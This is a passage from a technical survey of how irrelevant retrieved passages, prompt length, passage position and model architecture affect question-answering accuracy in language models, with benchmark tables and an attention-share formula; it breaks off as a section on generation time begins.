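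Du and colleagues also tried having the model copy out the relevant evidence and then answer from the copy alone, in a new prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's GSM8K accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it reached without filler. The method depends on the model copying the right evidence.

### More documents at the same length

Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, varied the number of documents while keeping the prompt length fixed. They used 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, each with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs. Two to four of these contain the facts needed to answer the question, and the rest are on related topics. The researchers cut the number of paragraphs to 15, 10, 8 and then only the supporting ones. Each time, they extended the remaining paragraphs with text from the same Wikipedia articles to restore the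 prompt's original length. The supporting facts stayed at about the same positions.

Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 generally did better with fewer documents, by 5% to 10% on average, even though the total length stayed the same, so length was not the only problem. The effect was clearer in the larger versions (70 and 27 billion weights) than in the smaller ones (8 and 9 billion). Qwen2 scored about the same with every number of documents, and slightly better with 8 or 10.

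The sets with fewer documents contained no less irrelevant text, because the added sentences were irrelevant too, but the text came from fewer articles. The added text may also have made the task easier by repeating some of the needed facts, since in the smallest set it came entirely from the articles that supply the answer.

All the models scored significantly higher when they received only the supporting paragraphs. Removing the other text both shortened the input and eliminated the distractors, so the gain cannot be attributed to either change alone.

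Levy and colleagues found that the larger models improved as the number of documents rose when the distractors were randomly chosen Wikipedia paragraphs. *The Powerless Noise* traced a similar gain to the instruction and the limit on answer length. Levy and colleagues did not vary their prompt, so the same explanation is possible for their result.

### The share of hard distractors at 128,000 tokens

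The most detailed experiment at fixed length is in *The First Drop of Ink*, an ICML paper by Gao, Chen and Huang (2026). They put a gold passage in every prompt and added distractors of about 100 to 150 tokens each until the prompt reached a set length between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that BM25 found for the question, after a language model removed any that contained the answer. The easy ones repeated a few sentences such as "The grass is green", and a third group was random Wikipedia passages. Gao and colleagues replaced a growing share of the easy or random passages with hard ones and shuffled all the passages.

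They tested four models on four question sets, with 200 questions from each set per setting. A language model judged the answers. These are the accuracies on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, where easy passages made up the rest of the filler. The number of hard passages is an estimate based on 125 tokens per passage.

| Hard share | Hard passages, roughly | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3-Next 80B |
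|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 87.0 | 68.0 | 91.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 85.5 | 69.0 | 88.0 |
| 5% | 50 | 76.0 | 42.5 | 87.0 |
| 10% | 100 | 72.5 | 45.5 | 84.5 |
| 40% | 400 | 66.0 | 41.0 | 82.0 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 62.0 | 32.5 | 77.5 |

Llama lost 25 points of accuracy in all, and 14.5 of them (58%) came with the first 10% of hard distractors. If every hard distractor did the same damage, that share would be 10%. The share was 63% for Qwen2.5 and 50% for Qwen3-Next. The text of Gao and colleagues' paper attributes the 58% to Qwen2.5, but its accuracy tables give that figure for Llama.

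The early loss is steeper in some tests than in others. On HotpotQA, whose questions need two facts, Llama's whole loss came within the first 10%. Qwen3-Next's loss in that range was only 22% of its total on PopQA, whose questions are about entities, and 32% on TriviaQA.

Ten percent of such a prompt is about 100 passages, far more than most systems retrieve. Llama lost about 0.15 points for each of the first 100 hard passages and about 0.01 for each of the next 900, so a designer choosing a K between 5 and 30 is entirely within the steep part of the curve.

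### The gold passage's share of attention

Gao and colleagues explain the curve with the softmax function. Consider the last token of the prompt, and suppose that every token of the gold passage has the same attention score z. Tokens of hard distractors score lower by a margin Δh, and tokens of easy distractors by a larger margin Δe. Let the gold passage have G tokens, the hard distractors H tokens in total, and the easy ones E. The gold passage's share of the attention is the sum of the weights on its tokens:

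α = G·exp(z) / (G·exp(z) + H·exp(z − Δh) + E·exp(z − Δe))

The factor exp(z) appears in every term and cancels:

α = G / (G + H·exp(−Δh) + E·exp(−Δe))

The question and the instruction would add another term of the same form to the denominator. It is omitted here.

The paper's version of this formula has 1 in place of both G's, on the grounds that the gold passage is short compared with all the distractors together. That treats the gold passage as a single token while still counting every token of the distractors. With 100-token passages, a margin of 2.5 and one hard distractor, the gold passage's share would then be 0.11, compared with 0.92 when G is kept.

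If all passages have the same length, that length cancels too. With h hard and e easy passages,

α = 1 / (1 + h·exp(−Δh) + e·exp(−Δe))

Gao and colleagues measured the margins in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked only at retrieval heads, the 1–2% of attention heads that put the most attention on the relevant passage. They used 50 questions to find these heads and another 150 to measure the margins, which were about 2 to 3 for hard distractors and 7 to 10 for easy ones. The average gap between the two was 5.83. A margin of 2.5 for hard distractors therefore goes with one of about 8.3 for easy ones, and the formula gives these shares for the gold passage:

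| Distractors in the prompt | All hard (margin 2.5) | All easy (margin 8.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.9998 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.998 |
| 30 | 0.29 | 0.993 |

Thirty easy passages barely reduce the share, while thirty hard ones cut it by more than two thirds. One hard passage adds as much to the denominator as about 340 easy ones, because exp(5.83) ≈ 340.

The formula also shows why the loss comes early. Fix the total number of distractors at N and let a share p of them be hard. The denominator becomes

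D(p) = 1 + N·exp(−Δe) + p·g, where g = N·(exp(−Δh) − exp(−Δe))

Since g is positive, D increases linearly with p, so α = 1/D falls. The slope of α is −g/D², so the curve is steepest at p = 0 and flattens as p rises. The second derivative, 2g²/D³, is positive, so the curve is convex whenever Δh is smaller than Δe. Restoring the gold passage's length changes the curve's height, but the curve stays convex.

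With 1,000 distractors and the margins above, the share of attention is 0.80 when no distractors are hard, 0.48 when 1% are, 0.11 when 10% are and 0.01 when all are. Making the first 10% hard accounts for 88% of the loss of attention.

Accuracy only loosely follows the gold passage's calculated share of attention. By the formula, the first 1% of hard distractors causes 40% of the total loss of attention, but it caused only 6% of Llama's loss of accuracy. When every distractor was hard and the gold passage's calculated share was about 0.01, Llama still answered 62% of the questions correctly.

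### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives every hard distractor the same margin, but in practice the margins vary. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) let the distractors' scores vary at random around a common average. The highest of N random scores tends to rise with N, so a long prompt is more likely to contain a distractor that scores close to the gold passage or above it. They prove that, in their model of a single attention step, the margin must grow at least as fast as √(log N) to keep accuracy at a fixed target.

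Variation in the margins matters even with few distractors, because the exponential function gives extra weight to the strongest ones. If the margins were normally distributed with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1, each distractor would add exp(−2.5 + 0.5) = 0.135 to the denominator on average, instead of 0.082. Ten distractors would then leave the gold passage with about 0.42 of the attention instead of 0.55.

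In the formula, length reduces accuracy only by adding tokens that compete for attention. Masked filler does not compete, so the formula predicts no loss from it, yet models lost up to 50 points in the test by Du and colleagues. The formula also predicts almost no loss from easy filler. This held for Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy on Natural Questions was 89.0% at 4,000 tokens and 87.0% at 128,000. But Qwen2.5 7B fell from 84.5% to 68.0% with only easy filler.

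The formula also describes only one attention step, whereas an answer depends on many heads in many layers, the model's prior knowledge and the order of the passages. Gao and colleagues tested whether giving the gold passage a larger share of attention would restore accuracy. They sharpened attention in Llama 3.1 8B at run time by dividing all scores by a temperature of 0.9 before the softmax. This raises a margin of 2.5 to 2.78, which should increase the gold passage's share beside ten hard distractors from 0.55 to 0.62. Accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors they tried. Their explanation is that the model learned its other weights at a temperature of 1, so changing the temperature at run time disturbs calculations that depend on the original setting. Sharper attention might still help a model trained with it from the start.

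### Filtering a long prompt

A filter that removes distractors also shortens the prompt. To find out which change helps, Gao and colleagues tested two filters on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The first removed only hard distractors from a prompt whose distractors were initially 80% hard and 20% random. The second removed only random distractors from a prompt with the reverse mix. Each filter removed about 20,000 tokens per step.

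| Prompt length in tokens | Hard share when the filter removes hard distractors | Hard share when it removes random ones |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 80% | 20% |
| 110,000 | 76% | 24% |
| 89,000 | 71% | 29% |
| 69,000 | 62% | 38% |
| 47,000 | 44% | 56% |
| 27,000 | 3% | 97% |

As the filter cut the prompt to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount whichever kind of text it removed. Removing hard distractors did better only in the last step. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the gain from filtering comes from the shorter prompt, and that removing hard distractors has an extra benefit only when almost none are left.

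The filter for random passages provides the better evidence that length itself reduces accuracy. It left about 26,000 tokens of hard distractors in the prompt throughout, and accuracy still improved. But the gain may not come from length alone, because random passages may do some harm of their own. At 128,000 tokens without any hard distractors, Qwen2.5 scored 68.0% on Natural Questions with easy filler and 44.5% with random passages.

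In another test, called proportional reduction, the researchers shortened the prompt from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens while keeping hard passages at 20%, 50% or 80% of it. Accuracy rose as the prompt got shorter, and the three curves largely overlapped. They attributed this to length alone, but the number of hard passages also fell, from roughly 210 to about 43 in the 20% version. By the attention formula, the gold passage's share of attention depends on that number, so the test reduced length and distraction together.

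The accuracy tables in the paper's appendix allow a comparison that avoids this problem. A prompt of 16,000 tokens with 80% hard distractors contains about as many hard passages, roughly 100, as one of 128,000 tokens with 10%. Only the amount of easy filler differs. These are the scores on Natural Questions:

| Reader | 16,000 tokens, 80% hard | 32,000 tokens, 40% hard | 64,000 tokens, 20% hard | 128,000 tokens, 10% hard |
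|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.0 | 25.0 | 35.5 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.0 | 53.0 | 62.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 86.5 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 |

Each score is based on 200 questions, so two scores near 75% must differ by about 8 points before chance is an unlikely explanation, assuming the scores come from different questions. Only Qwen2.5 clearly lost accuracy from the extra length. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-Next, eight times as much text made little difference to accuracy when the number of hard distractors was fixed.

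The same tables show how the two harms combine. The following scores are for prompts that contain only easy or only hard distractors besides the gold passage:

| Reader | 4,000 tokens, easy | 4,000 tokens, hard | 128,000 tokens, easy | 128,000 tokens, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76.0 | 57.5 | 55.5 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 82.5 | 87.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.5 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 32.5 |
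| Qwen3-Next 80B | 93.0 | 88.0 | 91.5 | 77.5 |

Llama 3.1 8B lost 2 points from length alone, 6.5 from hard distractors alone, and 27 from a long prompt full of hard distractors. For all four models, the combined loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses. Part of the reason is that the long prompt contains about 1,000 hard distractors and the short one about 30.

The 4,000-token columns matter most for a system that retrieves passages, because a prompt of that length holds 30 passages, a realistic number to retrieve. Replacing all the easy distractors in such a prompt with hard ones lowered accuracy by 5 to 10.5 points for the three larger models. Including three hard distractors (10% of the prompt) changed their scores by −2.5 to +0.5 points. Canedo found no measurable loss from up to 200 triples, which take up fewer tokens than the 30 passages and were mostly easy distractors.

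Gao and colleagues' experiments cannot support their advice that designers put retrieval precision ahead of recall, because every prompt contained the gold passage. The experiments measure only a1, the accuracy when retrieval succeeds, and a missing gold fact usually lowers accuracy by far more than 5 or 10 points.

### Newer models

*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, July 2025) reports tests of 18 models by Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew with the length of the prompt. The models also answered 306 questions about past conversations, once with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens) and once with the full history (about 113,000). All did better on the short version. These findings agree with the compounding in the Gao results, but Chroma has a commercial interest in the view that long prompts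 work badly. The distractor test used only one fact and four written distractors for each of two collections of text, and the conversation test changed length and distraction together.

Stronger models from 2026 lose less to ordinary filler. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, took questions about short factual sentences scattered through the text of novels, in prompts of up to 32,000 tokens, and cut the prompts to a quarter of their length. One version kept all the factual sentences and removed only text from the novels. Scores are the share of exact matches:

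| Reader | Full prompt | A quarter of the length, all facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.279 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.325 | 0.429 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.725 | 0.733 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.933 | 0.950 |

Removing the filler reduced both length and distraction, so the gain estimates their combined harm. The weaker models gained 8 to 10 points, while the stronger models' results changed by no more than chance could explain. When Arjmandi cut the same amount from the middle of the prompt, regardless of content, GPT-5.5 lost 61 points because the cut usually removed some of the facts. In a different test, on long conversations, Sonnet 4.6 lost 11 points even though only irrelevant turns were removed, so shortening a prompt is not always safe.

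*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) used the longest prompts and tested whether models could tell if a chain of citations connects two scientific papers when the prompt lists all the citations. From 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 71% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant. The kind of filler made no clear difference either, even when it was other citation lists in the same format, which are the hardest to tell apart from the relevant ones. But with at most 100 questions per setting, Gemini's 11-point drop is consistent with no loss and with a loss of more than 20 points. The shortest prompt was 200,000 tokens, so the test does not measure any harm that sets in below that length.

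## How encoder-decoder and decoder-only models handle long prompts

When Baek and colleagues raised the number of retrieved facts to 15 and 30, accuracy fell sharply for OPT but not for T0. OPT is decoder-only and T0 is encoder-decoder, so architecture may explain the difference. The two designs compute each fact's vectors from different information. It is hard to tell how much this affects accuracy, because models of the two designs usually also differ in training and size.

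### What each fact can draw on

When a decoder-only model reads the facts before the question, attention scores "New Orleans" using the same key whether the question asks where Alex Chilton died, when he died or what he did for a living. The vectors for each fact therefore have to hold the information needed to answer any question that might follow.

In an encoder, the keys depend on the question too, and the facts can influence each other regardless of their order. If the prompt gives Chilton's birthplace, Memphis, before his place of death, the vectors for Memphis can reflect the place of death, which matches the question better. In a decoder-only model, only the later fact can reflect the earlier one.

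The table shows what information a fact's vectors can contain under several arrangements. A prefix language model is a single network that removes the causal mask for the prompt and keeps it for the answer. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) describes the encoder-decoder model as an extension of this design that more clearly separates processing the prompt from generating the answer. Fusion-in-Decoder, covered below, encodes each passage separately.

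| Design and prompt | The question | Earlier facts | Later facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only, question last | no | yes | no |
| Decoder-only, question before and after the facts | yes | yes | no |
| Decoder-only, whole prompt written twice (second copy) | yes | yes | yes |
| Prefix language model | yes | yes | yes |
| Encoder-decoder | yes | yes | yes |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | yes | no | no |

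*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) shows how much accuracy can depend on the mask. It tested models on multiple-choice questions with a context passage placed either before the question and options or after them. When the passage comes last, the mask prevents a decoder-only model from using it to compute the vectors for the options. Decoder-only models scored 14.7 points lower with the passage last than with it first, and hardly better than with no passage at all. The encoder-decoder model Flan-T5 lost 2.3 points, and encoder-only models such as BERT, which cannot write free text, lost 0.02. The models also differ in size and training, but the mask would explain why the decoder-only models scored about as they did without the passage.

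Most retrieval prompts already put the question after the facts, so the remaining disadvantage of a decoder-only model is that it can't use the question while processing the facts.

### The position of the gold passage

Liu and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on where the gold passage stands. For each of 2,655 questions, they built prompts of 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The rest were the retriever's most relevant passages without an answer, in order of decreasing relevance. They then moved the gold passage and left everything else alone. These are the accuracies with 20 passages:

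| Place of the gold passage | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 1.3 | MPT-30B-Instruct | LongChat 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 68.6 |
| 5th | 57.2 | 55.9 | 51.8 | 57.4 |
| 10th | 53.8 | 56.8 | 52.2 | 55.3 |
| 15th | 55.4 | 57.2 | 52.7 | 52.5 |
| 20th | 63.2 | 60.1 | 56.3 | 55.0 |

Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest with the gold passage at the start or the end and lowest in between. With the gold passage in tenth place, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than the 56.1% it scored with no passages. But its accuracy varied by 22 points across positions, which was unusual. Claude 1.3 and MPT varied by less than 5 points, and LongChat's accuracy mostly fell as the gold passage moved later.

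Adding passages lowered accuracy most when the gold passage was in the middle of the prompt. For the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, going from 10 passages to 30 lowered accuracy from 61.0% to 50.9% when the gold passage was halfway through. Accuracy fell only from 76.9% to 73.4% when the gold passage came first, and rose from 62.5% to 63.7% when it came last. The loss from retrieving more passages therefore depends on where the retriever ranks the gold passage.

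The curve also appeared when the distractors were random passages, and when they were shuffled and the prompt said so. GPT-4 scored higher than the other models on a sample of 500 questions but had the same weakness in the middle of the prompt. Instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions, reduced the spread for MPT-30B from nearly 10 points to about 4, so it did not cause the pattern.

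Liu and colleagues then tested two encoder-decoder models. Flan-UL2 was instruction-tuned on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. With ten passages, about 1,500 tokens, its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points between the best and worst positions. With 20 and 30 passages, about 2,900 and 4,400 tokens, its accuracy also fell when the gold passage was in the middle. Flan-T5-XXL, trained on inputs of up to 512 tokens, showed a similar trend. Ten passages already exceed its training length, so the decline does not begin exactly at that length.

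Comparing Flan-UL2 only with GPT-3.5-Turbo overstates its advantage over decoder-only models. With ten passages, MPT-30B-Instruct, the best open decoder-only model, varied by 4.0 points, which is within about 2 points of Flan-UL2. LongChat varied by 13.6 points, so the two open decoder-only models differed far more from each other than MPT-30B-Instruct did from Flan-UL2.

Newer tests still find that position matters. In *EXCISE* (2026), nine models answered medical questions whose case description contained one distracting sentence. All nine were least accurate when that sentence came last, scoring 4.1 to 10.5 points lower than when it came at the start or middle. This complicates the common practice of putting the best-ranked fact nearest the question. Amiraz and colleagues found that the higher a retriever ranks an irrelevant passage, the more it distracts, so this order also puts the strongest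 distractors where they do the most harm.

The order of documents can matter less than their wording. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) measured what swayed Gemma 4, a recent Google model. Wording that made a source sound authoritative or recent moved the model's choice by 1.054 nats, a logarithmic unit. The difference between coming first and coming last was about 0.53 nats (twice the reported half-effect of 0.265), or half the size of the wording effect.

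When a question needs several facts, accuracy can also depend on whether those facts are next to each other in the prompt. In *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024) put two to four gold passages among 20 and found that GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-7B did better when the gold passages were together than when distractors separated them. They also had a language model reduce each passage to triples, which cut the average passage in HotpotQA from 69 words to 33. Accuracy then varied less with position, but it fell for both models, probably because the extraction lost facts needed for the answer. Triples taken directly from a knowledge graph would avoid this loss.

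### Putting the question first, or repeating the prompt

If decoder-only models do badly because they process the facts before they see the question, placing the question both before and after the facts should help. Liu and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In the first, the prompt listed 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the partner of a given one. With 300 pairs, about 15,000 tokens, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell to 45.6% at the worst position. When the given identifier appeared both before and after the list, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered every question correctly, and all the other models were nearly perfect at every length.

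On the second task, answering questions from Wikipedia passages, the same change raised accuracy slightly when the gold passage came first and lowered it slightly elsewhere. Not seeing the question first therefore explains the failures on lookup but not the U-shaped curve. In the lookup test, the model can tell whether a pair matches the identifier as soon as it reaches that pair. But a passage about the right person can look relevant until a better one appears, and a decoder-only model cannot revise the earlier passage's vectors.

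Liu and colleagues suggest that an encoder has an advantage here because its vectors for each document can reflect the documents after it. Their test does not address this idea, because putting the question first lets a decoder-only model's vectors for each document reflect the question but not later documents.

Writing the whole prompt twice lets a decoder-only model read the facts after the question and the question after the facts, because tokens in the second copy can attend to all of the first. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports 70 comparisons on Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched off. Repetition won 47 and lost none. With reasoning on, its effect was neutral to slightly positive, perhaps because reasoning models often learn to restate parts of the request. Repetition doubles the distractors as well as the gold fact, so the gold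 fact's share of attention stays the same under the formula in the previous section.

These results suggest that the mask still reduces the accuracy of current decoder-only models to some extent. They do not show that distractors cause the loss, because the comparisons covered a range of benchmarks and did not vary the number of irrelevant facts. *PARTREP* (2026) repeats only the tokens that a small added component selects as important, which approximates the benefit of repeating the full prompt while keeping the prompt shorter. This method worked across eight benchmarks on Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4.

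### OPT and T0

Baek and colleagues also varied the order of the triples, putting the most relevant ones at the top of the list, at the bottom next to the question, or in random places. Only OPT was sensitive to the order, and only on WebQSP, where it tended to answer with an entity from the first part of the prompt.

This preference may have contributed to OPT's fall at larger K. The standard KAPING prompt puts the best triple last, so a list of 5 starts with the fifth-ranked triple and a list of 30 starts with the thirtieth, which is far less likely to hold the answer. If OPT favours the top of the list, it would favour a worse candidate as K grows. Repeating the sweep with the triples in reverse order would test this.

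Decoder-only models differ in which end of the prompt they favour, so the mask does not determine it. OPT favoured the start. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B favoured only the end, while the 13B and 70B versions favoured both. In tests by Baker and colleagues, a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to longer prompts strongly favoured the start, although it shares most of its weights with the original. Size and training must therefore account for much of the difference.

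Several other differences between OPT and T0 could also explain why only OPT's accuracy collapsed:

- Instruction tuning. T0 is a version of T5 with further training on many tasks written as prompts, whereas OPT had no such training. The effect of this training is large. With ten triples on WebQSP with Wikidata, T0 11B scored 23 points higher than T5 11B, although both have the same architecture and size, and OPT 13B scored between the two.
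- Pretraining. OPT learned to predict the next token. The T5 models first learned to restore missing pieces of text, and Baek and colleagues used a version with additional next-token training.
- Size. At about 3 billion weights, the two models' scores on the same test were less than half a point apart. The gap appeared only between the larger models.
- Length. Thirty triples take about 400 tokens in plain prose, well within the 1,024-token input limit for T0. The test therefore shows nothing about T0 beyond that limit, where Flan-UL2's results suggest that an encoder-decoder model may lose its advantage.

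GPT-3 is the simplest evidence against an explanation based on architecture alone. It is decoder-only, like OPT, but its accuracy did not collapse at 15 or 30 triples.

### Encoding each passage separately

Fusion-in-Decoder removes the order of the facts from the problem. Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, built it from T5. The system joins the question to each retrieved passage and its title, and runs the encoder on each of these texts separately. The decoder then draws on all the encoder outputs together. In the notation of *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024), the answer is

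a = D([E(p̃_1); E(p̃_2); … ; E(p̃_n)])

where p̃_i is passage i together with the question, E is the encoder, D is the decoder, and the semicolons mean that the outputs stand one after another. Every passage's vectors reflect the question, and none reflect another passage or the passage's place in the list. Shuffling the passages therefore does not change the answer, so the model cannot have a U-shaped curve. The decoder's attention still has to divide a fixed total among all the passages, so distractors can still take attention from the gold one.

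Izacard and Grave gave the smaller version of the model, with 220 million weights, increasing numbers of 100-word Wikipedia passages. Accuracy kept rising up to 100 passages, with gains of 3.5% on Natural Questions and 6% on TriviaQA between 10 and 100. Most earlier systems that copied the answer out of a passage had done best with 10 to 20 passages.

Training explains part of this. Izacard and Grave also trained models on fewer passages and tested all of them on 100. They then gave these models 1,000 further training steps with 100 passages each. The scores are exact matches in percent:

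| Questions | 5 passages in training | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.8 | 42.3 | 45.3 | 45.7 | 46.5 |
| Natural Questions, after further training | 45.0 | 45.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 | |
| TriviaQA | 58.1 | 61.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 64.7 |
| TriviaQA, after further training | 64.2 | 63.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 | |

All the models in the table have the same architecture, yet the one trained on five passages scored 8.7 points lower on Natural Questions than the one trained on 100. Brief further training with 100 passages recovered 7.2 of those points. Much of the model's tolerance of irrelevant passages therefore comes from training on many of them. An off-the-shelf reader has not been trained on a particular retriever's mistakes.

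The model's small size is another reason to use a large K. The model can answer few questions from parametric knowledge, so each additional gold passage helps it more than it would help a model that can already answer many questions without retrieval. A drawback of encoding passages separately is that the encoder cannot connect two that are only useful together, which leaves that work to the decoder.

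### Pronouns and other people

Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, compared architectures on a much simpler task with a controlled number of distractors. The first sentence says, for example, that an accountant had eaten a big meal "so her stomach was full". Up to five sentences about a taxpayer follow, using a different pronoun. The model then has to fill in the missing pronoun in another sentence about the accountant, choosing among four sets of pronouns, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Two people who did the task each scored 99.8%.

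One distracting sentence lowered accuracy by 34 points on average. As more distractors were added, all the decoder-only models (OPT, Pythia and Llama 2) got steadily worse. The encoder-only models did worst with one distractor and then partly recovered. With five distractors, Llama 2 70B was right 37% of the time, while MosaicBERT, an encoder-only model with 137 million weights, was right 87% of the time. Decoder-only models increasingly repeated the distractor's pronoun, which accounted for nearly 85% of their clear-cut errors with the most distractors. Encoder-only models more often used the pronoun they preferred for the occupation when given no context.

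Gautam and colleagues suggest that attention in both directions helps a model link the two mentions of the accountant, and that training on next-token prediction favours recent words. But the correct pronoun always came first in their data, so a model that repeated the first pronoun would score 100%. The test therefore gives an advantage to models that prefer early text, and five distractors about the same taxpayer repeat one wrong pronoun up to five times. Putting the sentences in the opposite order could shrink or even reverse the gap between the two types of model.

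The researchers also scored the two kinds of model differently, scoring each word given all the others for the encoder-only models but given only the words before it for the decoder-only models. They tested the encoder-decoder model Flan-T5 separately by asking it to write the answer, as they did with the chat versions of Llama 2, and they report the same patterns of degradation in those tests. The 87% therefore comes from encoder-only models, which cannot serve as readers, and the study does not show that encoder-decoder models share their resistance.

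### Encoder-decoder models since 2025

Few recent large language models are encoder-decoders. The main exception is Google DeepMind's T5Gemma family. The developers initialized both an encoder and a decoder with the weights of a trained decoder-only Gemma model, then continued training. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) reports that the first generation, built from Gemma 2, clearly outperformed the original models after instruction tuning.

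The second generation starts from Gemma 3 and has versions with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion weights in each half. Google's *T5Gemma 2* announcement presents them as the first encoder-decoder models for long prompts. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025), in *T5Gemma 2*, compared them with Gemma 3 on two long-prompt tests. RULER contains artificial tasks such as finding planted items in a long text, and MRCR asks for one particular item among similar ones in a long conversation. These are the scores for the 4B models:

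| Test and prompt length | Gemma 3, before instruction tuning | T5Gemma 2, before | Gemma 3, after | T5Gemma 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 66.8 | 81.7 | 61.3 | 83.1 |
| RULER, 128,000 tokens | 51.7 | 57.6 | 46.9 | 39.5 |
| MRCR, 32,000 tokens | 46.5 | 49.4 | 50.3 | 69.8 |
| MRCR, 128,000 tokens | 37.8 | 39.8 | 41.9 | 57.7 |

T5Gemma 2 led in seven of the eight comparisons, although it was trained on inputs of at most 16,000 tokens. The developers credit the architecture, because the encoder has weights that only process the input and attention that runs in both directions. But T5Gemma 2 also has almost twice as many weights as Gemma 3 4B, was trained on about 2 trillion additional tokens, and had different instruction tuning.

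Model size does not fully explain the results on long prompts. Before instruction tuning, the T5Gemma 2 model with 1 billion weights each in its encoder and decoder scored 69.2 on RULER at 32,000 tokens, slightly above the larger Gemma 3 4B, though it scored lower on the other three tests. An encoder-decoder architecture is not enough for a high score either. The first T5Gemma has one too, but its largest version scored 0.0 on the same test, against 81.7 for the 4B T5Gemma 2. The developers had not yet adapted the first generation to long inputs.

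The extra training also weakened the model's recall of facts, which makes it more dependent on its retriever. On TriviaQA without passages, the 4B version of T5Gemma 2 scored 53.1 before instruction tuning, compared with 65.7 for Gemma 3 4B.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, came closest to training the two designs under the same conditions. They trained models of each from scratch, with 150 million to 8 billion weights, on the same 1.6 trillion tokens of text and then on the same instructions. Before instruction tuning, the decoder-only models were clearly better at answering questions, possibly because they had learned to predict every token while the encoder-decoder models had learned to predict only the second half of each text. After instruction tuning, the two designs performed about equally well at the same number of weights.

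In the most informative part of that study, the researchers changed only the attention mask. During instruction tuning, they let the input tokens of the decoder-only models attend to each other in both directions. This turned the models into prefix language models and substantially improved their accuracy. They did much better than the encoder-decoder models without worked examples in the prompt, and the two were nearly equal with examples. Reading the input in both directions therefore helps even when training is closely matched, and this benefit does not require a separate encoder.

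The benefit on long inputs is less certain. The decoder-only models had trained on 2,048-token inputs and predicted text about equally well up to 4,096 tokens, after which their predictions quickly got worse. The encoder-decoder models declined more smoothly but often did worse than the decoder-only models below 4,096 tokens. The researchers could not explain the difference. They tested how well the models predicted ordinary text and how accurately they performed 13 general tasks, but they did not vary the number of distractors.

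In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could combine scattered facts and rules to decide if a statement follows. They trained several small models on the task. When random characters replaced the words, BERT scored 61%, the encoder-decoder models BART and Flan-T5 scored 55% and 54%, and the decoder-only Qwen3 1.7B scored 53%. The gap between the encoder-decoder and decoder-only models is only 1 to 2 points, and the models also differ in their original training. GPT-5 scored 100% with no training on the task, but OpenAI does not disclose its architecture.

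*Seq vs Seq* (2025) released pairs of encoder-only and decoder-only models with the same data, architecture and training recipe. The pronoun task could be run directly on these pairs, which would give a cleaner test of distraction. Most designers have little choice between architectures because few encoder-decoder models are available. *UNREAL* (2026) gives this scarcity as its reason for rebuilding an encoder-decoder method, in which one model both retrieves and reads the passages, for decoder-only models.

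## What extra facts cost in generation time

Every retrieved fact lengthens the prompt, which adds to prefill, the processing before the first output token. Facts can also change the length of the answer, and generating an output token usually takes far longer than processing a prompt token. Adding facts can therefore reduce the total time if they shorten the answer.

### A model of generation time

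If the prompt has N tokens and the answer has m, generation time is roughly

T = f(N) + (m − 1)·d

where f(N) is the prefill time and d is the time for each further output token. The formula has m − 1 because prefill already yields the first output token. With K triples of about 13 tokens each, N = N₀ + 13K, where N₀ is the length of the instruction and the question. K affects the time through N, and through m if the facts make the reader write more or less.

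Zhang and Ma (2026), in *MemArena*, measured both parts on an NVIDIA DGX Spark, a small computer for running models locally. They sent each of four open models 70 prompts of about 160 to 12,600 tokens, one at a time, and had it write exactly 64 tokens. To the prefill times they fitted the curve

f(N) = a + bN + cN²

The linear term covers the layers that process each token on its own, and the quadratic term covers attention, which compares tokens in pairs. The last two columns of this table follow from the fitted values:

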